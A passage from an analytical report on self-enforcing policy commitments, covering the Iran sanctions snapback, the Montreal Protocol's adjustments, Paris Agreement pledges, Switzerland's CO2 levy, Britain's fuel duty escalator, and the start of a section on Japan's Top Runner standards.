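4. If it does not pass, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions, dating from 2006 to 2010, apply again when the 30 days are over.

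Suppose that Britain complains and Russia wants to protect Iran. The sanctions return unless the Council passes a resolution keeping them lifted, and Britain can veto that resolution. Russia cannot use its own veto to stop the sanctions, because nobody has proposed a resolution imposing them.

The procedure had two limits. The Council's power to use it would expire on 18 October 2025, and Iran had declared in the text of the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. A snapback would therefore tighten outside restrictions on Iran while freeing it, in its own view, from those it had accepted.

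### The failed American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. In August 2020, after the Council had rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran, the United States tried to use the snapback. It argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that nothing in the text had changed that. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, most of them arguing that a country that had left the deal could not be a participant.

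The countries holding the Council's presidency, Indonesia in August and Niger in September, declined to put the question to a vote. The United States argued that this made no difference because the sanctions would return if the Council did nothing, and in September it announced that they were back in force. Almost every other government carried on as before, and the UN Secretary-General took no steps to enforce the sanctions. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

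Resolution 2231 set out what would happen if the Council could not agree about Iran's conduct. It did not say how to settle a dispute over whether anyone had made a valid complaint, or who would settle it. The American attempt failed because most governments believed the 30-day period had never started.

### The return of sanctions in 2025

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019, about a year after the American withdrawal. By June 2025 it had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Enriching that uranium to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons would take little further work. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, did not file a complaint until 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the power to do so expired.

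The three European governments had reasons to delay the snapback. It could restore only the full set of old UN sanctions, and once used it could no longer serve as a threat. Iran had also warned that it might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The governments offered to put off the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, gave inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium. Under this pressure, Iran reached an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in Cairo on 9 September to resume inspections, but the Europeans judged that it had not met their conditions.

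On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted for it and nine against, with two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote. Both were five votes short of the nine they needed, so they would have failed even if no country had a veto. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

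Russia and China rejected the whole process. They argued that the three European governments had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves, for instance by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023. The Europeans replied that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were far more serious. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China told the UN that they considered Resolution 2231 expired and the matter closed.

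States divided in a similar way over compliance. The European Union and Britain restored their sanctions within days, and Japan and Turkey froze the assets of Iranian organisations and individuals. Russia and China did not recognise any new obligation. The old resolutions had relied on a Council committee and a panel of experts to look for violations, and at the end of 2025 Russia and China were still preventing the Council from reviving either body. The UN measures never banned trade in Iranian oil in general, so China's purchases are not a good test of compliance. Iran ended the Cairo arrangement in November, after the agency's board demanded more information about the uranium. The inspectors had not returned, even though the snapback had restored the sanctions in law.

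### What happened when nobody agreed

| Clause | Who judged that the condition was met | Result without agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 treaty, Article 21 | The party that wanted more ships | It exceeded its limit and the others could follow | Three navies claimed extra tonnage in 1936 |
| 1936 treaty, gun limit | Nobody had to, since the deadline passed without Japan's consent | The limit rose from 14 to 16 inches | The limit rose in April 1937 |
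| 1936 treaty, Article 25 | Each party for itself | All parties were free of the limits after three months | The parties agreed on 45,000 tons |
| Resolution 2231 | The participant that complained | Sanctions returned after 30 days | Sanctions returned in 2025, but Russia and China refused to apply them |

The naval powers could also have made the stricter limit the default. If Article 25 had kept the limit at 35,000 tons until all three parties agreed on a higher one, Britain could have held out for 40,000, and France, which wanted the smallest possible change, could have vetoed any increase. But the parties would have borne the burden themselves while Japan, which had promised nothing, went on building. The United States might well have refused to sign. A stricter default was easier to write into Resolution 2231 because it fell mainly on Iran, which had no vote in the Security Council.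 This method is harder to copy in an agreement among competitors, because each would have to accept a tighter rule on itself for something another had done.

Governments also acted much faster in the naval case. In 1938 Britain and the United States gave notice about seven weeks after Japan refused to share information, although they had no firm evidence against it. Britain, France and Germany had years of inspectors' reports on Iran but waited six years after the first breaches. The naval clause let the governments that used it do something they already wanted to do, whereas using the snapback put what remained of the nuclear deal at risk. An automatic penalty can still come very late if someone has to choose to start it and has good reasons not to.

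## Environmental treaties: the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 both have fixed timetables for reviews, so they depend less on a government choosing to act than the Iran snapback did. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments jointly tighten limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the new limits bind all of them. Each government in the Paris Agreement decides how much to tighten its own pledge on greenhouse gases.

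The Montreal Protocol's limits have ended almost all production of the chemicals it first listed, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. Even if governments keep their Paris pledges, warming would reach about 2.6°C by 2100, well above the agreement's limit.

### How the Montreal limits tighten

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard coolant in refrigerators, and manufacturers also used them in spray cans and foam. When CFCs reach the upper atmosphere, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light.

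The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits each country's production and consumption of these chemicals. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, and each chemical counts in proportion to the damage it does to ozone. For the main CFCs, the limits are percentages of the country's 1986 levels.

Under *Article 6*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, the parties had to assess the limits in 1990 and must do so at least every four years after that. At least a year before each assessment, they appoint panels of experts to report on the science, the technology and the costs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels*, major reports appeared in 1989, 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2002. That record is better than those of most of the American review promises that McCray, Oye and Petersen examined.

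Article 6 does not oblige anyone to act on an assessment. Article 2, paragraph 9, provides the means, in a procedure called adjustment:

1. The secretariat circulates a proposed change at least six months before the parties meet.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change, subject to a second condition.
3. The decision is "binding on all Parties", in the words quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

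A government that dislikes an adjustment cannot opt out of it, though it can leave the treaty on a year's notice. The two-thirds majority needed in a vote originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest users a veto if they acted together. UNEP's text of the 1990 London Amendment replaces this requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. If 70 developing countries and 50 others vote, a proposal needs 80 votes, including at least 36 from the first group and 26 from the second. The parties have always reached consensus and never taken such a vote, but a lone objector has less power when the others could outvote it.

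Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add a new chemical or change the treaty's institutions, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting of June 1990 produced both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect for every party on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect in August 1992. A later amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, added a family of coolants that warm the climate, and the United States took six years to ratify it.

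An adjustment can be as small as a change to one number. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on HCFCs, less harmful chemicals that often replaced CFCs. A country's HCFC limit includes this percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption. For a country that had consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs that year, the change lowered the limit by 300 tonnes a year, without any parliament having to ratify it.

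### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol would have halved CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Within about five years, two rounds of adjustments had turned that cut into a phase-out.

| Decision | Limit for industrial countries, as a share of 1986 levels |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
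| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Under the original schedule, a country that consumed 100 units of CFCs in 1986 could have consumed a total of 575 units from 1996 to 2005. The London schedule allowed 95, and the Copenhagen schedule allowed none except for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties from September 1993.

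Even the original 50 percent cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore have kept the cut in place even if all the others objected. As with Resolution 2231, the drafters made the stricter outcome the default if parties disagreed.

New findings prompted both rounds. In 1988 a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere, and by then researchers had traced the hole over Antarctica to CFCs. The 1991 assessment found losses in spring and summer too, when more people are outdoors. But the limits did not change automatically with ozone readings, and governments could have done nothing in response to the reports.

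### Why governments agreed to so much

One explanation is that CFCs turned out to be easy to replace, though that was not obvious in 1987. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and expanded it again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. In early March 1988 it still told American senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. After the NASA panel reported later that month, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

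The prospect of limits on ozone-depleting chemicals helped lead companies to develop substitutes, which then made stricter limits acceptable. A company that had invested in the substitutes also gained from an early ban on the old chemicals, because customers would have to switch. It lost less business to competitors when the limits tightened, because they had to meet the same limits.

The history of methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes, shows how much substitutes mattered. The parties listed it in 1992 and later used adjustments, the same procedure as for CFCs, to bring its phase-out in industrial countries forward to 2005. The procedure could not make switching inexpensive, and many American growers said they had no adequate replacement. For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and it continued to use exemptions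 for another decade.

The small number of producers also helped, since governments had to deal with a few large chemical companies instead of millions of households. But this did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 atmospheric scientists used data from monitoring stations to show that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

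The treaty gave countries with few CFC factories a reason to join by penalizing them if they stayed out and paying them if they joined. Neither substitutes nor the number of producers explains why these countries joined.

The penalty was a set of trade limits in Article 4. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them. From 1993 they also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered extending the restrictions to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, but decided this was not feasible. A country outside the treaty could avoid the limits by showing that it complied with the treaty's controls.

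These limits become more powerful as membership grows. Suppose a country outside the treaty saves $20 million a year by keeping CFCs in its refrigerators and makes $50 million a year from exporting them. If members buy a fifth of its exports, staying out costs it $10 million, which is less than it saves. If they buy four-fifths, staying out costs it $40 million, so it would do better to join. The limits also stop a factory from escaping the rules by moving abroad and selling back to its old customers.

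In 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had stayed out after 1987, even though the protocol already included trade limits. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries with low consumption also had ten extra years to comply, so their CFC phase-out came in 2010.

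The timing suggests that money was decisive for China and India, but the ban on products was also approaching when they joined. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, also joined in 1992, and its case fits the trade explanation better. Russia was already a member, but it missed the 1996 deadline and closed its CFC plants in 2000 with foreign funding. Substitutes and concentrated production best explain how fast the limits tightened, and trade limits and payments why almost every country accepted them.

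The United States also had an unusually strong interest in acting. The EPA's analysis in the late 1980s implied that the skin cancer deaths avoided would be worth far more to Americans than the cost of the cuts, even if no other country made any. The United States, which had the largest producer, was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, so Montreal is weaker evidence about commitments that put a party at a competitive disadvantage.

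### Pledges that each country tightens for itself

Governments found it much harder to set common limits on greenhouse gases than on ozone-depleting chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for industrial countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. The Paris Agreement drew in almost every country by letting each choose its own target.

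Each government must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Under Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last. The drafters used "shall" for the duty to submit a pledge but the weaker "will" for the duty to improve it. Each government judges for itself whether its new pledge is an improvement.

In 2020, Brazil kept its Paris Agreement target of a 43 percent cut in emissions by 2030 but raised its estimate of emissions in 2005, the base year, from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. The same percentage cut then allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. No rule prevented this increase, though Brazil restored the lower figure in 2023.

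Article 14 of the Paris Agreement provides for a global stocktake, a review of collective progress, in 2023 and every five years after that. The stocktake does not assess individual countries, and each government decides how to respond to the results. A separate committee looks into missed duties, but under the agreement it cannot punish anyone.

The first stocktake ended with a call to move away from fossil fuels, which governments were supposed to take into account in their 2025 pledges. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, noted that only a third of the new plans submitted by the end of September 2025 supported this move. At the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, a dispute over the same language contributed to the collapse of the main agreement. According to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, an account for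 a campaign group critical of the EU, the parties also failed to agree on guidance on what pledges should contain. That item moved to the next session under a procedural rule.

### The 2025 round of pledges

The new pledges, with targets for 2035, were due on 10 February 2025. Dunne (2025) found in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* that only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline. The parties that missed it produced 83 percent of global emissions. Dawn's *Almost all nations miss UN deadline for new climate targets* (2025) counted only ten parties on time. The United States was one of Dunne's 13, because the Biden administration had submitted its pledge in December 2024. A month later, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

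Most governments eventually submitted a pledge. By September 2025, 64 parties had submitted or announced new ones. *The new NDCs for 2035*, by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, counted 104 with new 2035 emissions targets by the end of March 2026. A draft decision at Antalya, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), put the total at 167 on 18 November, 21 months after the deadline. Lateness carried no penalty, but the duty to submit a pledge seems to have had some force, though the duty to improve on the previous pledge had much less.

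Each year UNEP estimates how much the world will warm by 2100. Warming has about a two-thirds chance of staying under each of the figures below.

| UNEP report | If governments meet their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The improvement of 0.3 degrees in 2025 overstated the effect of the new pledges. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, changes in method accounted for 0.1 degrees and the American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1, leaving about 0.1 degrees from the pledges themselves. Tandon and Keating added that no member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its target for 2030.

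ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reported that the UN's 2026 warming projection was 0.1 degrees above the top of the previous year's range. UNEP attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), which used separate calculations, projected 2.6°C of warming if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier.

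Fully implementing the pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, but returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would take a 45 percent cut, according to UNEP's 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). A separate UN report, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), estimated a cut of only 6 percent from 2019 levels, when about 60 percent was needed. The estimates use different base years, but the pledged cuts fall far short in both.

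The gap between pledges and the 1.5°C path can also shrink because the path is revised to allow more warming. UNEP put the gap at 16 billion tonnes a year in 2035, but the previous year's method would have given 25 billion. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who worked on the report, explained that past delays had made the old path unattainable, so UNEP used a new one in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C instead of 1.6°C. If a treaty had tied stricter pledges to the size of this gap, the change of path would have reduced the pressure on governments just as the outlook worsened.

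Rogelj also pointed out that the countries on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than their current trends would deliver. Tandon and Keating gave Turkey and Russia as examples of countries likely to cut faster than they had promised. Enel's 2025 bond had the same weakness, because the company's emissions already met the target. A government that expects to face a harder target every five years has a reason to start with an easy one, so that it can easily show progress later. Outsiders cannot easily tell this ratchet effect from reluctance to cut emissions.

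UNEP estimates that the policies in place in 2015 would have led to just under 4°C of warming, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, and it called the Paris Agreement's role in the decline "pivotal". Solar and wind power also spread faster over that period than even the most optimistic forecasts. The agreement probably encouraged some of the investment in solar and wind, but the projections cannot show how much would have happened without it.

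### What leaving costs

The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. The first lasted from November 2020 to February 2021. UNEP's 2025 report still included the American pledge, although the government had disowned it months before. Without that pledge, the total emissions cut expected by 2035, compared with 2019, falls from 12–15 percent to 9–11 percent.

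If a country leaves the Montreal Protocol, the remaining parties must restrict trade with it. The Paris Agreement has no such penalty. In 2026 the EU began charging importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. The charge depends on those emissions and any carbon price already paid, not on whether the exporting country belongs to the Paris Agreement. Many developing countries that are members of the agreement regard the charge as an unfair trade barrier.

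Trade limits like Montreal's would also be much harder to apply to carbon. Only certain products contained CFCs, and customs officers could work from a list of them, but almost everything countries trade takes energy to make. If only a few countries restricted that trade, they would incur high economic costs and put little pressure on the rest.

A government can also weaken its pledge without leaving the agreement. Climate Action Tracker lists Canada and New Zealand, which are both still members, with the United States among the governments rolling back their policies.

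### What happens automatically

| | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What governments report | Production and trade of listed chemicals | National emissions and progress on their own pledges |
| What the calendar requires | An assessment at least every four years, plus any reductions already scheduled | A new pledge and a global stocktake, each every five years |
| Who decides to tighten | All parties together | Each government for itself |
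| What binds a government without its consent | An adjustment, six months after notice | Nothing |
| What happens if nobody acts | The existing schedule continues | The old pledge stays |

A measurement alone cannot tighten the rules of either treaty, whereas missed emissions targets have raised Switzerland's carbon levy. Even if ozone loss doubled, the Montreal limits would stay the same until the parties met and changed them. Once the parties adopt an adjustment, it takes effect automatically, even in countries that would have preferred to wait. Under the Paris Agreement, only the deadlines for new pledges are automatic, and nearly every government missed the February 2025 deadline.

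For the Paris pledges to tighten automatically based on measurements, governments would have to agree in advance how to divide the gap of 16 billion tonnes. Dividing it according to current emissions would give China the largest share, while using past emissions or income would shift more of it to the United States and Europe. The Montreal parties settled a smaller version of this dispute by requiring the same percentage cuts from industrial countries and giving developing countries ten more years and financial help. Governments have argued over how to divide climate commitments since the early 1990s, and the Paris Agreement attracted so many members partly because it left the question open.

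## Taxes that rise by rule: the Swiss carbon levy and British fuel duty

Unlike the Montreal and Paris rules, Switzerland's tax on heating fuels rose automatically. Between 2008 and 2022, it went up when emissions from heating missed a target, until it reached its legal maximum. Britain adopted a simpler rule in 1993, which raised its tax on petrol and diesel every year by more than inflation. The finance minister dropped the rule in 1999, and the main rate has not risen since early 2011.

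### How missed targets raised the Swiss levy

The Swiss CO2 levy covers heating oil, natural gas, coal and other fossil fuels burned for heat or electricity. In 2005 the Federal Council, the country's executive, proposed a rate of 35 francs per tonne of CO2, according to the Swiss government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008*. Parliament chose instead to start at 12 francs and go to 24 and then 36 only if emissions stayed too high. The levy skipped the 24-franc step because emissions in 2007 were low enough, then rose straight to 36 francs in 2010 because emissions in 2008 were too high.

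The *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* let the Federal Council raise the rate to as much as 120 francs if emissions missed interim targets. The Council set out the steps in the *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions*, which it could amend without a vote in Parliament. It later added a final step for 2022.

| Levy from January | Francs per tonne | Missed target (heating emissions as a share of 1990 levels) |
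|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 12 | 94% in 2006 |
| 2010 | 36 | 86.5% in 2008 |
| 2014 | 60 | 79% in 2012 |
| 2016 | 84 | 76% in 2014 |
| 2018 | 96 | 73% in 2016 |
| 2022 | 120 | 67% in 2020 |

In 2016 and 2018, the size of the Swiss levy's increase depended on how far emissions had exceeded the target. The levy rose to 84 francs in 2016 because emissions in 2014 were above 78 percent of the 1990 level. If they had been between 76 and 78 percent, it would have risen to 72 francs. Enel's bondholders, by contrast, got the same 25 basis points however far the company missed its target.

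A missed target raised the levy unless someone intervened. The Federal Office for the Environment publishes each year's emissions figures the following July, according to *CO2 statistics*, and any increase in the levy took effect the next January. The ordinance had no provision for lowering the levy again if emissions later fell.

Heating emissions fell by 31 percent between 1990 and 2020, too slowly to meet any of the targets in the table. The levy was therefore never high enough to achieve the cuts the government wanted, though each missed target made emissions more expensive the following year.

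### The increase after the referendum

In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a new CO2 law. It would have raised the levy's ceiling from 120 to 210 francs and added a tax of 30 to 120 francs on airline tickets, according to Swissinfo's *CO2 tax rise supported by three-quarters of Swiss residents*. As the title suggests, the law had once looked likely to pass easily.

The next month, the environment office published the figures for 2020. Emissions were 31 percent below the 1990 level, short of the required 33 percent. Swissinfo reported that emissions from heating oil and gas had dropped by just 1 percent in a year, despite a mild winter. The levy therefore rose by a quarter on 1 January 2022. Le News' *Swiss CO2 taxes to rise in 2022* (2021) described the mechanism as automatic.

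Swiss voters had rejected a replacement for the old law, so that law and its ordinance stayed in force. The Federal Council could have cited the referendum as a reason to amend the ordinance and cancel the rise, but it let the rise go ahead. The levy then stayed at 120 francs after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared. Britain responded to the higher prices by cutting its fuel duty by 5 pence a litre in March 2022.

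### Refunds, exemptions and the law since 2025

The levy raises around 1.2 billion francs a year, and two-thirds of that goes back to the public and businesses, according to the Federal Office for the Environment. Every resident gets the same amount, deducted from their health insurance bill, and employers get a share based on their payroll. The remaining third pays for better-insulated buildings, renewable heating and new technology.

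A refund of this kind doesn't weaken the incentive to burn less fuel, because it doesn't depend on how much a household burns. A family of four that uses 2,000 litres of heating oil a year produces about 5.3 tonnes of CO2 and pays roughly 640 francs in levy. At around 60 francs a person, it gets about 240 francs back. A family of the same size with a heat pump gets the same refund and pays no levy.

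Companies that use a lot of energy can avoid the levy. Large emitters take part in emissions trading instead, and others can promise the government to cut their emissions. Under the 2011 law, a company that broke such a promise had to pay 125 francs for each excess tonne. The exemptions mean that a Swiss manufacturer doesn't necessarily lose business to a foreign rival when the levy goes up. They also gave companies a reason to support the law. Some of its provisions, including exemptions, were due to expire at the end of 2021, and Parliament extended them after the referendum.

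Under a revised law that took effect in 2025, Switzerland aims to halve its greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 compared with 1990. The levy remains at 120 francs, however, and the environment office says that current legislation does not provide for further increases. Exempt companies must now promise to cut emissions by an average of at least 2.25 percent a year, down from 2.5 percent, according to Enerdata's *Switzerland enacts stricter CO2 emission rules with retroactive effect*. The automatic mechanism worked each time it was tested until the levy reached its ceiling. Parliament then chose not to renew it, so the levy will not rise if heating emissions miss the next target.

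### The British fuel duty escalator

The Conservative government announced the fuel duty escalator in March 1993, partly to meet the climate commitments it had made at the Rio summit the year before. At first the duty was to rise each year by at least 3 percent more than retail prices. The government soon raised this to 5 percent, and Labour raised it to 6 percent after winning the 1997 election. According to *Road transport fuel prices, demand and tax revenues* (Salmons, 2011), duty on unleaded petrol rose 83 percent between March 1993 and March 1999, from 25.76 to 47.21 pence a litre, while retail prices rose by about 18 percent.

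Despite its name, the escalator required the Chancellor to announce a new rate and Parliament to enact it every year. Hansard (1999) records a debate on the clause that enacted that year's rate. If a Chancellor did nothing, the duty would stay the same in pence and inflation would gradually reduce its real value.

Cheap oil made the early rises easier to bear. By March 1999, duty and value added tax made up 86 percent of the price of unleaded petrol. *The petrol tax debate* (Smith 2000) found that British tax on unleaded petrol was the highest in Europe, 20 percent above the tax in second-placed France. A Conservative MP was already attacking the policy in 1998, though his own party had introduced it. Hauliers protested in 1999, and the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that everyone in road transport thought the escalator was "crippling the industry".

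In November 1999 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, ended the escalator and said he would decide on fuel duty one Budget at a time. He promised that any future rises above inflation would be smaller and would pay for roads and public transport. Smith doubted that this promise meant much, because the government could count the earmarked money towards transport spending it would have made anyway.

Brown dropped the escalator ten months before lorry drivers and farmers blockaded the refineries in autumn 2000, though people often blame those protests for its end. By the time of the blockades, oil had become expensive again and the duty was rising only with inflation. The blockades helped bring about a cut. By March 2001 the duty had fallen by 2 pence a litre on the cleaner grades of petrol and by 3 pence on the cleaner grades of diesel, according to the UK government's *Historical hydrocarbon oils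 duty rates*, and it then hardly changed for about six years.

Ending the escalator roughly halved the expected climate benefit. In March 1999 the Treasury estimated that the escalator would save 2 to 5 million tonnes of carbon a year by 2010 if it ran until 2002 (Hansard, 1999). When Brown ended it, the Treasury put the savings from the increases since 1996 at 1 to 2.5 million tonnes, according to edie's *UK fuel tax earmarked for public transport*.

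Salmons calculated what would have happened if the escalator had continued from 2000 to mid-2010. At 3 percent above inflation, the duty would have reached 88 pence a litre, and the government would have collected £61 billion more in duty and the tax on it. At 6 percent, the duty would have been almost 120 pence and the extra revenue about £100 billion. The actual duty in June 2010 was 57 pence. These estimates allow for people buying less fuel, but not for the likelihood that some government would have abandoned the escalator as petrol approached £1.91 a litre.

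### Fifteen cancelled rises

Labour later planned a second, gentler escalator that would raise the duty each year by inflation plus a penny. The coalition government cancelled it in the 2011 Budget and cut the duty by a penny. It introduced a "fair fuel stabiliser" instead, under which the extra penny would return if oil fell below a trigger price, which the government suggested should be about $75 a barrel. Oil fell to around $50 in early 2015, but the duty stayed frozen.

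Every government since 2011 has said that fuel duty will rise with inflation. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, lists each change of plan in *Fuel duties*. Between 2012 and 2025, Chancellors from both main parties cancelled 15 planned inflation-linked rises and postponed several others.

The 5-pence cut of March 2022 was supposed to last 12 months. It was still in place in November 2025, when the government announced that it would withdraw the cut in three stages between September 2026 and March 2027 and then raise the duty with inflation. In May 2026, as the war with Iran drove up fuel prices, the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, put off the first stage until the end of the year (RAC Foundation, *Fuel duty rise postponed*, 2026). On 28 October a new Chancellor, John Healey, extended the cut and deferred the inflation rise until 1 July 2027 (HM Treasury, *Budget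 2026*, 2026). Diesel was close to its record price of £2 a litre (Lyon, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The duty is therefore still 52.95 pence, only about 8 percent higher in cash terms than in March 2000.

In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the OBR puts the cost of the freezes and the 5-pence cut at £139 billion between 2010–11 and 2027–28, compared with raising the duty in line with inflation. Salmons' figure uses a different baseline, so the sum of the two would not be meaningful.

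### Why the Swiss levy rose and British duty did not

A missed target gave the Swiss government a public reason for each increase. The levy did not rise when emissions met the target for 2007, which showed that the condition was genuine. The British escalator had a climate purpose but no emissions target to stop it, and the Treasury wanted the revenue. Smith pointed out that these aims conflicted, since the government would lose money if people drove less. Motorists had good reason to suspect that the tax would go up whatever they did. But the 2011 stabiliser also had a measurable trigger, and the government did not go through with the rise the first time the oil price should have triggered it. A condition may therefore help a government defend a rise without ensuring that it happens.

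It is less clear how much the refund helped. The law that voters rejected in 2021 would also have returned much of the money, and a deduction of about 5 francs a month on a health insurance bill is easy to overlook. Refunds also remove one reason to keep a tax, because a government that returns most of the revenue loses little by cancelling an increase. British Chancellors have cancelled increases even though they then had to borrow more, cut spending or find the money elsewhere.

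Britain's state pension suggests that larger payments to voters can protect an automatic rule. Under the "triple lock", the pension goes up each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 percent. A government could abandon this promise about as easily as a fuel duty rise, but ministers have suspended part of it only once since 2011, though the current government plans to weaken it from 2030. Pensioners notice whether their pension rises, whereas few Swiss households would miss their refund. The OBR projects that pension spending will grow from 5 to 9 percent of national income over 50 years, and estimates that the triple lock accounts for about a third of that growth.

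Exemptions probably mattered more than refunds because they went to the companies with most to lose. A Swiss cement works in the emissions trading scheme, for example, had little reason to organise against the levy. British hauliers had no comparable exemption, and they competed with foreign firms that could buy cheaper fuel abroad. They could also block refineries and bring the country to a halt within days. The Swiss exemptions left some of the largest polluters outside the tax, so the effect on emissions depended on how demanding those companies' alternative obligations were.

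Petrol stations display their prices on large signs, and many drivers buy fuel every week. Households see the Swiss levy on their invoices, but they may order heating oil only once or twice a year, and tenants often pay for heating as part of a larger bill. The levy is therefore less visible than fuel duty, even though the two taxes rose by similar nominal amounts per litre. At 120 francs a tonne, the levy adds about 32 centimes to a litre of heating oil, or roughly 25 pence at the exchange rate of early 2022. The British escalator added 21 pence to a litre of petrol, but over six years instead of fourteen and in money that was worth more.

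Switzerland never applied the levy to petrol or diesel. Fuel importers instead paid for emission cuts elsewhere, at first through a small "climate cent" on each litre. Opponents of the 2021 law campaigned partly on the higher petrol prices it might bring. The Swiss case is therefore not evidence that a target, a refund and exemptions would have kept a tax on drivers in place.

The two countries also differed in what it took to stop a rise. The Swiss levy rose unless the Federal Council, whose seven members come from rival parties, changed its own ordinance. In Britain, the Chancellor could stop a rise by leaving it out of the Budget. This difference fits the evidence better than the other explanations, but it doesn't account for everything. Britain's 5-pence cut was due to expire unless ministers renewed it, so the higher rate was the default, yet they have extended the cut six times. The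 US Congress likewise overrode scheduled cuts to Medicare payments year after year. A stricter default offers little protection when the people who can override it face pressure to do so every year and face no consequences for giving in.

British budget rules reward a Chancellor for promising a fuel duty rise and cancelling it later. Parliament requires the OBR to base its forecasts on stated policy, so the forecasts include revenue from planned rises, even though previous Chancellors have repeatedly cancelled such rises. In October 2026 the government was on course to meet its main budget target for 2029–30 with £15 billion to spare. If the freeze continued until then, borrowing that year would be £4.3 billion higher, using up more than a quarter of that margin.

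## Japan's efficiency standards that follow the best product on the market

Japan's Top Runner programme bases its efficiency targets on products already on the market, whereas the Swiss and British governments set out in advance how far their taxes would rise. The Japanese government finds the most efficient air conditioner or refrigerator on sale, and every maker must raise its average efficiency to about that level some years later. By November 2025 the programme covered 32 kinds of product, including cars and windows (Kim, 2025, *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*).

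Japan has had efficiency standards since 1980, but officials mostly negotiated them with industry and seldom revised them (Arakawa and Akimoto, 2015, *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*). By the 1990s, appliances had stopped becoming more efficient from one generation to the next, according to Nordqvist's *The Top Runner policy concept*. Japan revised its energy conservation law in 1998, after the Kyoto Protocol, and the Top Runner programme began the next year.

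### From the best model to the next target

The official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), describes a cycle that works like this:

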